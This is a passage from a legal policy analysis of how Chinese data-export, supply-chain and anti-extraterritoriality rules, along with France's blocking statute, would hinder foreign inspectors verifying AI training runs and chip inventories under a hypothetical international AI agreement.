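The better reading is that Article 36 does not apply to handovers to a treaty organisation that China has joined, because the organisation belongs to no foreign country and China has accepted its work, though this depends on official interpretation. The answer is clear only if the operator gives the log to a Chinese ministry and the ministry passes it on, because the ban does not cover handovers to Chinese authorities.

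Officials would have strong reason to treat the inspectorate as a foreign enforcement body if an engineer privately gave it evidence of an undeclared run, but little reason to do so if an operator gave it a log that the government wanted it to see. The legal uncertainty therefore mostly affects whistleblowers, whose evidence the inspectorate would need if the government were violating the treaty.

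A treaty organisation that China has not joined is in a worse position. The textual argument is the same, because the organisation is still not an institution of any one country. But all its members would be foreign, and China would not have agreed to its inspections or its data-sharing rules. The EU's situation is similar, and the Chinese authorities would probably treat the organisation as foreign. It would still be unclear whether its work counted as law enforcement, but the authorities could avoid that question by declaring its demands improper under Decree 835. If its findings led to restrictions on chip sales to China, Article 14 of Decree 834 would also allow countermeasures against the organisation by name.

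Another country's AI safety institute is certainly foreign, since it is part of a foreign government, but it is unclear whether it counts as a "law enforcement" body. Such institutes mostly test models and publish research, and they do not prosecute companies. Read literally, Article 36 would let the engineer send the log to one without approval, but Zhou and colleagues' reading would not. Their more cautious reading has force because an institute may belong to a department that also enforces the law. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls on AI chips, so a log sent there for research could end up as evidence in a smuggling case. Because the law is open to interpretation, a company's lawyers would almost certainly tell it to apply for approval. The same doubt would arise if American officials inspected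 Chinese sites under a purely bilateral agreement, because the recipient would then be the US government.

The answer is clearest for a private evaluator, such as a California nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. It is neither a court nor a public authority, so giving it data does not in itself breach Article 36, however broadly officials read "law enforcement". But if the evaluator is working for a foreign agency or has promised to pass its results to one, giving it data could count as an indirect disclosure to the agency.

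A private evaluator would face other obstacles. The Overseas NGO Law of 2016 (National People's Congress text) requires foreign nonprofits, including think tanks, to register with the police before they set up an office to work in China. Decree 835 also provides for a Malicious Entity List of foreign organisations and individuals that promote or take part in improper foreign measures. According to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, the list is generally meant for politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers rather than commercial businesses. An evaluator that had campaigned for a foreign government's limits on Chinese AI would fit that description better than a commercial testing company.

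None of these distinctions helps if the log contains state secrets or intelligence, because the word "overseas" in Article 111 of the Criminal Law covers any of the four recipients based outside mainland China.

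## Chinese rules that stop data leaving or being collected, whoever receives it

China's export rules apply whoever receives the data, so an operator in Guizhou could break the law by sending a training log to an AI inspectorate even if Chinese officials accepted that the inspectorate was not a foreign enforcement body. Other rules restrict gathering supply-chain information inside China and transferring technology to foreigners. These rules apply in addition to Article 36 of the Data Security Law, so one file might need several approvals.

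### General, important and core data

The Data Security Law grades data by the harm that a leak or tampering could do. General data, the lowest grade, needs no security review before it leaves China unless it contains personal information. DLA Piper's *China's Free Trade Zone Negative Lists* (2026) defines important data as data that relates to particular topics, groups or regions, or reaches a certain precision or scale, and whose leak or tampering could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Article 21 of the law reserves the highest grade, core data, for data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests.

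A collection of records can be important data even if no single record is, because classification takes scale into account. One company's chip count may reveal little, but a register of every large AI data centre in China would show the country's computing capacity, and officials could plausibly grade it as important or even core data.

Ministries and local governments are supposed to publish catalogues of important data for their own fields. A national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, offers general guidance to companies and regulators (Huld, *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data*). Its Annex G sets out how to identify important data. According to CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies export controls, the standard took effect in October 2024 and is only recommended. It may carry more weight than that status suggests, since Chinese regulators have relied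 on a recommended standard when enforcing the law on sensitive personal information (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, 2026).

DLA Piper finds most of the industry guidance too general to determine whether a particular file is important data, and considers the "negative lists" of China's free-trade zones the clearest guide so far. A negative list names the data that needs an official procedure before export and the conditions each entry must meet. Companies in the zone may export other data without the procedure.

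Companies must identify their own important data and report it. If the regulator agrees, the company has to use more secure systems, commission annual audits and obtain approval from both the data regulator and its industry regulator before any export. Since August 2026 it must also assess its data risks every year and submit a report, which the internet regulator shares with the police and state security authorities, according to National Law Review (2026). DLA Piper therefore advises companies to be careful about formally reporting anything as important data.

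In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration relaxed the rules on data exports. A company need not treat data as important for export purposes unless a department or region has told it to or has published the classification. An operator could rely on this for its training logs today, but a ministry could end that protection by notifying the operator on the day a verifier's request arrived.

### The security assessment

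Important data needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before export. So do large exports of personal information and any personal information that an operator of critical infrastructure sends abroad, apart from some exempt cases. According to Chambers, remote access counts as a transfer, so an inspector in Geneva who opens a log on a server in Guizhou causes an export. Reading the same log at the data centre is not an export unless the inspector then sends or carries the data out. The export rules therefore favour designs in which inspectors examine logs on site and take away only a verdict.

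The exporter assesses the risks itself, then applies through the provincial internet regulator and submits its draft contract with the recipient. The national office has 45 working days from accepting the case to decide, and can extend that. It considers whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data is, and how well the recipient and its country would protect it. An approval lasts three years.

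Unlike Article 36, this procedure has a known office and a deadline, and a three-year approval could cover weekly uploads of logs. The contract would be harder for a verification body to accept. The contract must restrict the recipient from passing the data on, but an inspectorate would probably have to report its findings to its member states. A treaty organisation might also refuse to take on contractual duties to the company it was inspecting.

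The Cyberspace Administration reported that by March 2025 it had refused 7 of 44 applications involving important data. The 44 applications covered 509 data items, of which it allowed 325 to leave China. Partial approval may be enough for a car maker, but it would leave the same gaps in compute accounting as a log that the operator had filtered.

### Fines

Article 46 of the Data Security Law punishes the unlawful export of important data with a warning and an optional fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the fine is 1 million to 10 million yuan, and the authorities may close the business. Responsible staff face fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million in serious cases. The maximum fines are twice those for giving data to a foreign enforcement body without approval.

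Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal information and important data in mainland China and to pass a security assessment before sending any abroad (CSET translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Critical information infrastructure means networks in fields such as telecoms, energy and finance whose failure could seriously harm the country. A large cloud provider could fall into this category if its regulator designated it.

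Until an amendment took effect in January 2026, the law set its own fine of up to 500,000 yuan for unlawful exports by these operators. Article 71 now refers such cases to other laws, so the Data Security Law's maximum fine of 10 million yuan presumably applies to exports of important data.

Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law sets a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan when neglected security duties lead to a large-scale data leak. An employer could therefore face a penalty if an engineer copied a large archive of logs for a verifier and the authorities found the company's controls inadequate. The law's 10 million yuan fine is for security failures with exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

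Chinese regulators enforce the export rules. Chambers describes a case that the authorities publicised in September 2025, in which they penalised a multinational for sending users' data abroad without the required assessment, proper notice or separate consent. The case concerned personal information, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat technical records.

### The probable grade of each kind of evidence

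The most relevant official text is the negative list for Beijing's free-trade zone, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2024), which has a section on AI training data. *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (Beijing Daily, 2026) reports that the city reissued the list on 11 May 2026, kept the AI section and extended the scheme to the whole city. The list does not name training logs or chip inventories, so the grades in the table are inferences.

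| Evidence | Probable grade | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Training log showing dates, chips used and power | General | Checkpoints, source code or test results in the same file |
| Inference log | General, but subject to the personal information rules | Conversations that touch on national security, or a very large number of users |
| One company's chip inventory | General | Chips at critical infrastructure or military sites, or a national register |
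| Supply-chain documents | Uncertain | Evidence of what a key industry can produce |

The AI section counts sensitive, high-value research and development data as important data if it bears on the industry's competitiveness. Its examples include algorithm source code, base-model data and test data, but its notes limit the section to training data, defined as the samples fed into a model. Read strictly, that definition excludes logs, so a Beijing company could send them abroad without an assessment. But it would also exclude source code, one of the section's own examples, so officials may read the section more broadly than its notes suggest.

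How the data is classified affects how thoroughly a verifier could check a training run. Counting chip-hours requires only dates and quantities, which look like general data. Repeating part of the run requires the code, the training data and the checkpoints. The checkpoints are saved copies of the partly trained model and would probably count as base-model data. So an operator could be free to export the log but need an assessment before anyone abroad could confirm it.

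Exporting the training data could also require an assessment if the data contained personal information. Beijing's local rules require one once a company has exported text containing sensitive information on 100,000 people in a year, or audio or images covering 50,000. The ordinary national limit is lower, at 10,000 people.

The list's closest entry to chip inventories is in its section on cars. It covers data that someone could use to sabotage the supply chain of key equipment, such as unpublished purchases by critical infrastructure operators. The same reasoning could apply to a record of which AI chips a state grid company had bought. CISTEC notes that the national standard also treats data on export-controlled items and restricted technologies as important. An ordinary inventory should fall outside that category because serial numbers don't show how a chip works, but a file of technical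 specifications for a controlled chip might fall within it.

Supply-chain documents are the hardest to classify. According to DLA Piper, Guangxi's negative list includes data gathered through commercial due diligence or credit checks if it reflects a key industry's competitiveness or supply-chain capabilities. A foundry's order book, which a verifier could use to estimate how many AI chips China makes, fits that description well. The list formally binds only companies registered in Guangxi's zone, but DLA Piper thinks the lists may influence regulators elsewhere, and Beijing has a procedure for applying lists written by other provinces.

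### User conversations in inference logs

An inference log that links conversations to an account is personal information. Removing the account name may not anonymise the log, because people often mention their employer, street or children's school. Chinese law counts information as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person from it or restore what was removed.

The route out depends on how many people's information the company has exported since 1 January. Chambers gives these thresholds for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure:

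| People whose information has left China this year | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, nothing sensitive | No export procedure |
| 100,000 to 1 million, nothing sensitive | Official standard contract, or certification |
| Fewer than 10,000, sensitive information | Official standard contract, or certification |
| More than 1 million, or more than 10,000 with sensitive information | Security assessment |

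Sensitive information includes health, religion, financial accounts, movements and anything about children under 14. Users tell chatbots about all of these. If a verifier asked for the conversations of one user in 1,000 from a service with 60 million users, the sample would cover 60,000 people, which is below the first threshold. But if one in five of them had mentioned an illness, the sample would contain sensitive information on 12,000 people, and the company would need a security assessment.

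Some transfers face fewer restrictions. Data that a company collected from users abroad and brought to China only for processing may leave without an export procedure, if no domestic personal information or important data was added. A verifier studying how a Chinese model is used in Brazil might get the usage logs this way. A list of 3,000 employees from which to choose interviewees would also fall below the lowest threshold for these procedures if it left out identity and bank account numbers. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law also allows exports under a treaty that China has joined.

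### Gathering supply-chain information

Article 13 of State Council Decree 834, in force since April 2026, applies to those who gather information, unlike the export rules, which apply to the sender. It covers any organisation or individual that investigates or collects information about industrial and supply chains inside China in violation of Chinese laws, regulations or departmental rules. The relevant departments are to deal with violators according to law. Under an AI agreement, this would put the inspectors at risk.

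The decree defines neither "industrial chain" nor "supply chain". CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* interprets "industrial chain" as running from research and raw materials to sales, which would cover almost everything a chip verifier might ask about. Sidley's *China’s New Supply Chain Security Regulations* predicts that the government will include integrated circuits among the "key sectors" it lists for closer protection. According to Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts*, the list will probably lead to new restrictions on collecting and exporting data in those sectors.

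Lawyers disagree about whether Article 13 forbids anything new. Zhong Lun presents it as a ban on unauthorised audits and a direct response to the labour and environmental checks that Western laws require of importers. CTILS's *China Rolls Out Dedicated Countermeasure Provisions on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* goes further and says companies in China should obtain proof that a foreign body has the Chinese government's approval before helping it collect information. On that view, a server maker in Shenzhen could not fill in a foreign inspector's questionnaire until it had seen that proof.

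Other firms think the article creates no new prohibition. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* calls it a cross-reference to existing data and national security law and concludes that legitimate audits remain lawful, though riskier. CMS agrees but thinks the article's broad wording might still cover routine questionnaires. In *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), Debevoise also reads the article as repeating existing bans, and expects those bans to cover unapproved audits for compliance with the US law against imports made with forced labour.

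The text supports Steptoe's reading, because the article applies only to conduct that already breaks another rule. It does not require a supplier to ask for proof of approval, so the CTILS advice is best read as a precaution. But the existing rules are broad, and White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* notes that the article also covers breaches of "relevant national provisions" without identifying them. A company therefore cannot be sure it has checked every rule that might apply.

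China's Statistics Law requires approval for surveys carried out on behalf of foreigners. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and later fined it about $1.5 million under that law, reportedly over work on forced labour in Xinjiang. A verifier that asked 40 data centres how many chips they had would be doing something very like a survey and could need approval whichever reading of Article 13 is right.

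Sidley lists the inquiries that call for most care, including facility audits, assessments of production capacity and data collection for foreign regulatory purposes. An AI inspectorate would routinely carry out the first two. However, White & Case expects enforcement to concentrate on activities the authorities see as harming national interests. Steptoe thinks due diligence is more likely to be acceptable under a multilateral framework that China has joined. An inspectorate that China had joined would therefore be safer than a private evaluator asking the same questions for a foreign government. None of these firms cites a penalty imposed under Article 13 itself.

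According to The Next Web, the State Department and two other US agencies warned in an advisory published on 30 November 2026 that Decree 834 could lead to penalties for due diligence and audits. The warning concerns what the decree would permit, and it came from a government that wants American companies to depend less on China.

### Controls on technology

China also restricts exports of technology, and some material a verifier might want is both technology and data, such as source code or process details. The Technology Import and Export Regulations cover transfers out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. An inspection does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

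Decree 837 tightened the rules for companies that invest abroad. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 5 May 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, Xinhua reported. According to Zhong Lun, it forbids investors to transfer controlled technology and related data by sending staff abroad or training people there, and violators can lose the right to invest abroad for up to three years. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks this closes a gap, because earlier controls focused on formal licences and technical services. CISTEC (2026) says the decree ties an investor's transfers of technology and data to the existing rules on each.

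The decree would rarely apply to a handover of logs, because giving evidence to an inspector is not an investment. But it could matter for a Chinese developer that builds a data centre in Malaysia. If its engineers had taken restricted training methods there without a licence, records of the training run could reveal that breach as well as the run's size, so the company would have its own reason to keep inspectors away.

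In October 2026 China proposed placing its own advanced chip designs under export controls, according to The Next Web. If an agreement relied on security features inside chips, a verifier would want these designs to check that a Chinese chip logs its activity accurately and has no hidden way to switch the logging off. The proposal would probably not restrict records of a chip's location and serial number, since these would not reveal its design.

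China's Export Control Law treats a transfer to a foreign organisation or individual as an export even if it takes place inside the country. Once a design became a controlled item, an engineer in Shanghai could need a licence from the Ministry of Commerce to show the files to a foreign inspector on site, even though on-site inspection avoids the data-export assessment. Exporting without a licence carries a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or five to ten times the value of the illegal business if that value exceeds 500,000 yuan.

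The ministry can also ban dealings with a particular recipient. On 9 October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them, on its Unreliable Entity List of foreign companies subject to trade restrictions. Earlier that month TechInsights had reported finding parts made by TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The ministry barred the company and its subsidiaries from trade with China and new investment there. It also forbade organisations and individuals in China to do business or cooperate with them, and specifically to send them data or give them sensitive information.

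Under such a listing, even general data may not go to the named company, so the grade of the data no longer matters. TechInsights, a private company, had established where AI chips came from, which is also what an official chip verifier would do. If the ministry listed a private evaluator in the same way, people in China could not lawfully send it a log or answer its questions. Beijing can reverse these decisions quickly, and in November 2025 it suspended several other listings from that year under a trade truce with Washington.

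## Chinese orders not to assist a particular foreign investigation

A non-assistance order targets one foreign measure, unlike China's handover bans and export rules, which apply all the time. The Ministry of Justice issues these orders under State Council Decree 835, which was published and took effect on 13 April 2026. The ministry has used the decree twice so far, both times against European Commission demands for information held in China.

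### How the ministry bans a foreign measure

The decree deals with "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning a foreign state's use of its own law on matters elsewhere in a way that China considers illegitimate. Under Article 6, the Ministry of Justice decides with other departments whether a measure fits that description. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) gives the official wording, which requires the ministry to weigh four factors:

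1. whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations;
2. whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct it is trying to regulate;
3. whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the lawful rights of Chinese citizens and organisations;
4. any other factor the ministry ought to consider.

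The decree does not state how many of these must count against a measure. CMS calls the standard deliberately broad and thinks companies will struggle to predict which foreign requests will fall under it. The ministry may investigate and consult the foreign side before it decides. Anyone may suggest a measure for the ministry to examine, so a data centre operator that did not want to open its records could ask the ministry to forbid it from opening them.

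If the ministry finds the measure improper, it may publish an announcement that serves as the non-assistance order. Mei notes that the ban binds people of any nationality. The decree does not define "assist", but the ordinary meaning would include answering an investigator's questions from memory, which Article 36 of the Data Security Law does not seem to cover.

It is less certain that the ban depends on the announcement. CMS treats the ban as a result of the announcement, and both known cases fit that reading. But the sentence imposing the ban does not mention an announcement, and the decree permits but does not require the ministry to publish its finding. A company that answers a foreign demand before any announcement is probably safe, though the text does not guarantee it.

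A Chinese citizen or organisation that genuinely needs to comply with the foreign measure because of special circumstances can apply to the ministry for an exemption. The applicant must give facts and reasons and state how much help it wants to provide, and officials may then permit that much. Article 6 sets no deadline for a decision, and CMS found no public precedent for an exemption. The ban binds everyone, but only Chinese citizens and organisations may apply for an exemption, so on a literal reading a Canadian engineer at a data centre in Guizhou could not apply in her own name.

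### What can happen to people who help

Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* has an unofficial English translation of all 20 articles of the rules. Under Article 12, government departments may inspect the premises of anyone they suspect of helping with an improper measure, and read and copy documents there. Article 13 allows them to call that person in for an interview and order a change of conduct. The Ministry of Justice can then issue a prohibition order forbidding particular people or companies to carry out the measure.

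Anyone who breaks a prohibition order faces the penalties in Article 17. The authorities can exclude the offender from government contracts and foreign trade, bar the offender's data transfers to and from other countries, restrict travel and residence, and impose a fine, for which the decree sets no maximum. An AI company with users abroad might lose far more from the data restriction than from a fine, and an engineer might be unable to leave the country.

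Article 17 does not mention people who ignore a public announcement but have received no prohibition order. Under the decree itself, they seem to risk only an inspection, an order to change their conduct and a lawsuit. The ordinary fines for breaching Article 36 could also apply.

Article 14 lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue in a Chinese court anyone who harms their lawful rights by carrying out or assisting an improper measure. They can seek damages and an end to the conduct. According to Xinhua's official summary, government authorities will guide and support these suits. If an engineer's logs led other countries to stop selling chips to her employer, the wording would let the employer sue her for its losses, which could be many times larger than any fine on an individual.

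Under Article 8, the government can refuse visas to foreign organisations and individuals on the Malicious Entity List, freeze their property in China, bar them from investing and fine them. The government can also forbid people and companies in China to give them data or personal information. (Geopolitechs translates the list's name as "unreliable entities", which usually refers to a separate list that includes TechInsights.)

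These restrictions can extend to any organisation that the listed body controls or helps to run, so a verifier could not avoid them by opening a subsidiary. A listed body can apply for relief by showing that it has corrected its conduct. A company that needs to deal with a listed body can apply for permission under Article 11, which, unlike Article 6, does not limit applications to Chinese parties. As of late August 2026, CMS knew of no listings or prohibition orders.

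### The separate order about sanctions

On 2 May 2026, two weeks before its first announcement under Decree 835, China used an older set of rules against American sanctions. The United States had sanctioned five Chinese companies for trading in Iranian oil, which froze their American assets and barred transactions with them. *从制度到实践*, by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), describes how MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, responded by ordering that nobody recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. It was the first such order MOFCOM had issued.

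The legal basis was MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). These rules apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese people or companies from trading normally with a third country, in this case Iran. Decree 835 leaves such disputes to other provisions.

| Measure | Issued by | Who must obey | Consequences | Known uses |
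|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking order under the 2021 rules | MOFCOM | The public | Warning, order to correct, fine | US sanctions on five companies, May 2026 |
| Announcement under Decree 835, Article 6 | Ministry of Justice | Any organisation or individual | Inspection, order to correct, lawsuits | Nuctech, May 2026; JD.com, August 2026 |
| Prohibition order under Decree 835, Article 13 | Ministry of Justice | Particular organisations or individuals | Trade, data and travel restrictions, fine | None by late August 2026 |

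Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* uses "prohibition order" for the Nuctech announcement. That name can mislead, because the ministry made the announcement under Articles 3 and 6 and did not address it to particular people.

The 2021 rules would not normally apply to an AI verifier's request for logs, because the request would not stop anyone from trading. They could apply if governments enforced an AI agreement through sanctions, for example by forbidding a Chinese developer to rent chips from a company in Malaysia.

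### Nuctech

The European Commission's dispute with Nuctech, the state-owned scanner maker, began two years before the decree. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission investigate whether money from non-EU governments distorts competition in the EU. In April 2024, Commission officials inspected Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands and sought access to employees' emails. The employees worked for Nuctech's EU companies, but Mei explains that their emails were stored on the parent company's servers in China.

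The Polish and Dutch companies asked the EU's General Court to suspend the Commission's demands, arguing in part that complying would break Chinese law. The court's president refused on 12 August 2024, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed their appeal on 21 March 2025. Both judges decided only whether to suspend the demands while the main case continued.

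According to Mei, the EU's position is that companies that choose to do business in its market cannot, in principle, use a non-EU country's law to justify breaking mandatory EU rules. Otherwise, a company could put its emails beyond the Commission's reach by storing them in a country that bans handing them over.

The Commission continued and opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025. According to MOFCOM, the Commission also compelled Chinese banks to cooperate and demanded a large amount of information in China that was unrelated to the case. Investigators in a subsidy case have an obvious reason to seek bank records, since a government can support a company through cheap loans.

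On 15 May 2026, China's Ministry of Justice declared the European Commission's cross-border investigative practices in the Nuctech case improper and barred anyone from carrying them out or assisting with them. The ministry accused the Commission of "wantonly demanding extensive and unnecessary cross-border information", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026). The ban took effect the same day (Yang, *China hits back in EU subsidy probe dispute*, 2026).

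Until then Nuctech could cite only general Chinese laws. The announcement allowed it to cite an official ban on helping with this particular investigation, but Mei does not expect the ban to work as a defence in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for withholding information, and Mei thinks it could also draw adverse conclusions about Nuctech's subsidies if the company refuses to provide it. He thinks Nuctech can escape this conflict only through an exemption from the Ministry of Justice. He considers Chinese enforcement largely symbolic against people in the EU who have no assets in China, but it is a more serious threat to Nuctech, whose parent company is based there.

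### JD.com

The Commission still opened an in-depth investigation into JD.com's bid for Ceconomy, the German owner of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, on 28 May, 13 days after the Nuctech announcement. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) puts the bid at $2.5 billion and cites a Reuters report that this was the first in-depth investigation of a Chinese takeover under the regulation.

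According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the Commission suspected that JD.com may have received cheap finance, tax benefits and grants from China in the three years before it announced its bid for Ceconomy. The Commission thought this support could have helped JD.com offer shareholders a high premium and could have discouraged rival bidders.

The Ministry of Justice responded on 19 August with its second announcement. Several reports, including Semafor's *China blocks EU anti-subsidies probe of JD.com* (2026), suggest that the ministry banned the whole investigation. CMS reads the announcement as blocking only the demands for information. This narrower reading fits the wording better, because the announcement refers to "certain cross-border investigative practices".

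Record holders have to judge for themselves which demands are excessive. A bank in Shanghai might reasonably think the terms of a loan to JD.com were relevant to a subsidy case, but if the ministry disagreed, the bank would have broken the ban. CMS warns that the announcement could also affect suppliers and customers whom the Commission asks for information. Cautious companies will probably withhold more than the ministry meant to block.

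The ministry does not issue these announcements automatically. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation of Goldwind, a Chinese wind turbine maker, in February 2026, but at the end of November the US government still counted only the Nuctech and JD.com cases as uses of the decree.

### Whose demands are excessive?

Beijing objects to the scale of the demands as well as the location of the data. In January 2025, after its own investigation, MOFCOM concluded that the Commission's practices under the regulation were barriers to trade and investment, and called for dialogue to resolve the matter. It complains that the investigations have since become more frequent and have disrupted the business of Chinese companies and banks in Europe. According to Global Times, a spokesperson also accused the Commission of opening cases on too little evidence and running them without enough transparency.

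The Commission argues that because Nuctech sells scanners in the EU and JD.com wants to buy a European retailer, EU law covers the effect of their subsidies on the EU market, even if the subsidies were paid in Beijing. On this view, as Mei puts it, storing emails on a parent company's servers is a matter of corporate organisation and does not limit the Commission's jurisdiction.

The complaint about breadth is more persuasive for the banks, which are third parties, than for the emails of employees in Europe. But some of the disputed bank information must be relevant, because cheap finance was one of the suspected subsidies to JD.com and the lender's records would be the natural place to check for it.

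The United States joined the dispute on 30 November 2026 with an advisory on Decree 835 and five other Chinese decrees. In the accompanying fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted, it warned that Decree 835 could expose American companies to penalties, lawsuits and asset seizures for obeying US sanctions and export controls. Stan (2026), in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, reports that the issuing agencies also saw risks for shareholders, staff and their families.

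The advisory's warning about Decree 841 would matter to an engineer who helped a verifier, because the decree allows exit bans on Chinese citizens who break rules on export control or technology transfer. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) reports that China has already restricted travel by AI executives and their families.

A MOFCOM spokesperson replied on 1 December that the decrees were defensive, followed international practice and did not target any country, and that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about. The spokesperson blamed American sanctions and export controls for the risks to business (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026).

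Neither government is a neutral judge of the other's laws. The advisory describes what the decree permits, but its only examples concern EU investigations, and it cites no American company punished for obeying American law. MOFCOM can fairly point to other countries' blocking statutes, but its reassurance does not help a company that faces a lawful demand in one country and a ban on answering it in the other. The Korea Times' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026) quotes an unnamed State Department official saying the decrees' "cumulative effect" could influence companies' decisions. The official is probably right on that narrower point, since companies have to plan for powers that China has not yet used.

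### An order against an AI verifier

Suppose Malaysia has joined an AI agreement and China has not. A Chinese company runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and the agreement's verification body asks the local subsidiary for six months of training logs, which the parent company keeps on servers in Hangzhou. One can only infer how Decree 835 would apply, but the facts closely resemble those of Nuctech.

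The Ministry of Justice could find that the demand reached too far into China and announce a ban on assisting with it. The ban would cover the subsidiary's engineers, the parent company and any contractor who could copy the logs. The verifier could not easily avoid this by asking for less, because compute accounting needs nearly complete logs. The ministry objected to similarly broad requests in both EU cases.

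If the announcement covered only requests for information held in China, the verifier might still be able to count the chips in Malaysia and measure the site's power use. This would show how much computing the site could do but not which training runs it had carried out. An announcement that covered the whole inspection would also put Chinese staff at legal risk even for showing the inspectors around.

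If China had joined the agreement, the ministry would have weaker grounds for an order. It could still accept inspections in general but declare one request excessive, much as in the JD.com case, where it did not dispute the EU's power to investigate. The operator would then need an exemption from the ministry that issued the order. A whistleblower would be worse off, because she would have to reveal her identity and evidence to the government before she could lawfully help.

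The government can also act quickly. The ministry announced its ban less than three months after the Commission opened the JD.com investigation, and the decree lets it act at any point before the data is transferred.

MOFCOM's 2021 rules protect treaties more explicitly than Decree 835 does. In the Chinese text, Article 3 of the rules commits the government to observing the treaties it has concluded and performing its international obligations, so a blocking order like the one of May 2026 should leave those obligations intact. Decree 835 has no equivalent sentence. Its references to treaties and international law, in Articles 4 and 6, do not allow a company to disregard an announcement because it believes a treaty requires it to hand over the logs.

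## The French blocking statute

France's blocking statute, Law 68-678 of 26 July 1968, exempts disclosures made under treaties more explicitly than the Chinese rules do. Both of its prohibitions begin "subject to treaties or international agreements", so a person who hands over information in the way a treaty provides commits no offence. For disclosures outside a treaty, the law can be harsher on individuals than Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, because a breach can lead to prison.

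The text the Sénat (1968) adopted covered only shipping information. In July 1980, Parliament widened it to cover almost any business information. Saffroy and Bastien (2023), in *French Blocking Statute, a revival*, describe the law as a reaction to discovery in American litigation, which fits the 1980 version better than the original.

### The two prohibitions

The statute's main provisions are Articles 1 and 1 bis. *Rapport d'information sur la guerre économique* (Plassard, 2025), a report to the National Assembly on economic warfare, reproduces the amended text.

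| | Article 1 | Article 1 bis |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | French nationals, residents of France, and managers, agents and staff of any organisation with a seat or branch there | Anyone |
| Forbidden act | Communicating information | Requesting, seeking or communicating information |
| Recipient | Foreign public authorities | Anyone, if the information is meant as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings |
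| Information | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information whose disclosure could harm French sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order | Any information of those five types |
| Exceptions | Treaties and international agreements | Treaties and international agreements, and laws and regulations in force |

Article 1 applies wherever the communication takes place, whatever form it takes, and wherever the data is stored. A French engineer in Singapore who describes a training run from memory to an American official could breach it, although Article 36 of the Chinese law would probably not cover a Chinese colleague who did the same.

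Article 1 bis has no harm test, so even a data centre's electricity bill could fall under it if someone wanted the bill as evidence abroad. The article also binds the person who requests the evidence. Rouhette, Barda and Aramouni, lawyers in the Paris office of Signature Litigation, conclude in the Law Gazette that foreign claimants who seek documents directly from French defendants are themselves in breach.

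An individual who violates either article faces up to six months in prison, a fine of up to €18,000, or both. The maximum fine for a company is €90,000, according to the government's March 2026 reply to a written question from the deputy Lachaud, *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*. A conviction also goes on the criminal record and can exclude a company from some public contracts, a justice ministry official said at a round table held by the law firm Skadden in Paris in November 2023. For a cloud provider that sells to the French state, that exclusion could cost far more than the fine.

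### The one conviction

The only reported conviction arose from a dispute over Executive Life, an American insurance company. Gibson Dunn (2008) traces the dispute to 1998, when California's insurance commissioner began investigating a French consortium led by Crédit Lyonnais, a state-owned bank, over an allegedly fraudulent takeover in the early 1990s. In April and December 2000, the federal court in California that heard the resulting lawsuit sent letters of request under the Hague Evidence Convention for documents held by MAAF, a French mutual insurer, so the approved channel was already in use.

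At the end of that year, a lawyer in France working with the commissioner's American counsel contacted a former director of MAAF. The Cour de cassation's judgment, published in English as *In re Advocate Christopher X* (2007), gives only the lawyer's first name. Christopher X told the former director that the board had been badly informed about the purchase and that decisions had been taken "in the corridors". The appeal judges thought he was saying something false to find out the truth. A correction from the former director could have shown that the board knew what it was buying.

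The former director replied that he had never taken a decision in the corridors on any board he had sat on. According to the blog Conflict of Laws, he then wrote to the French prosecutor about the conversation. MAAF filed a complaint that led to a judicial investigation, and the Paris Court of Appeal fined the lawyer €10,000 in March 2007. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, dismissed his appeal on 12 December 2007.

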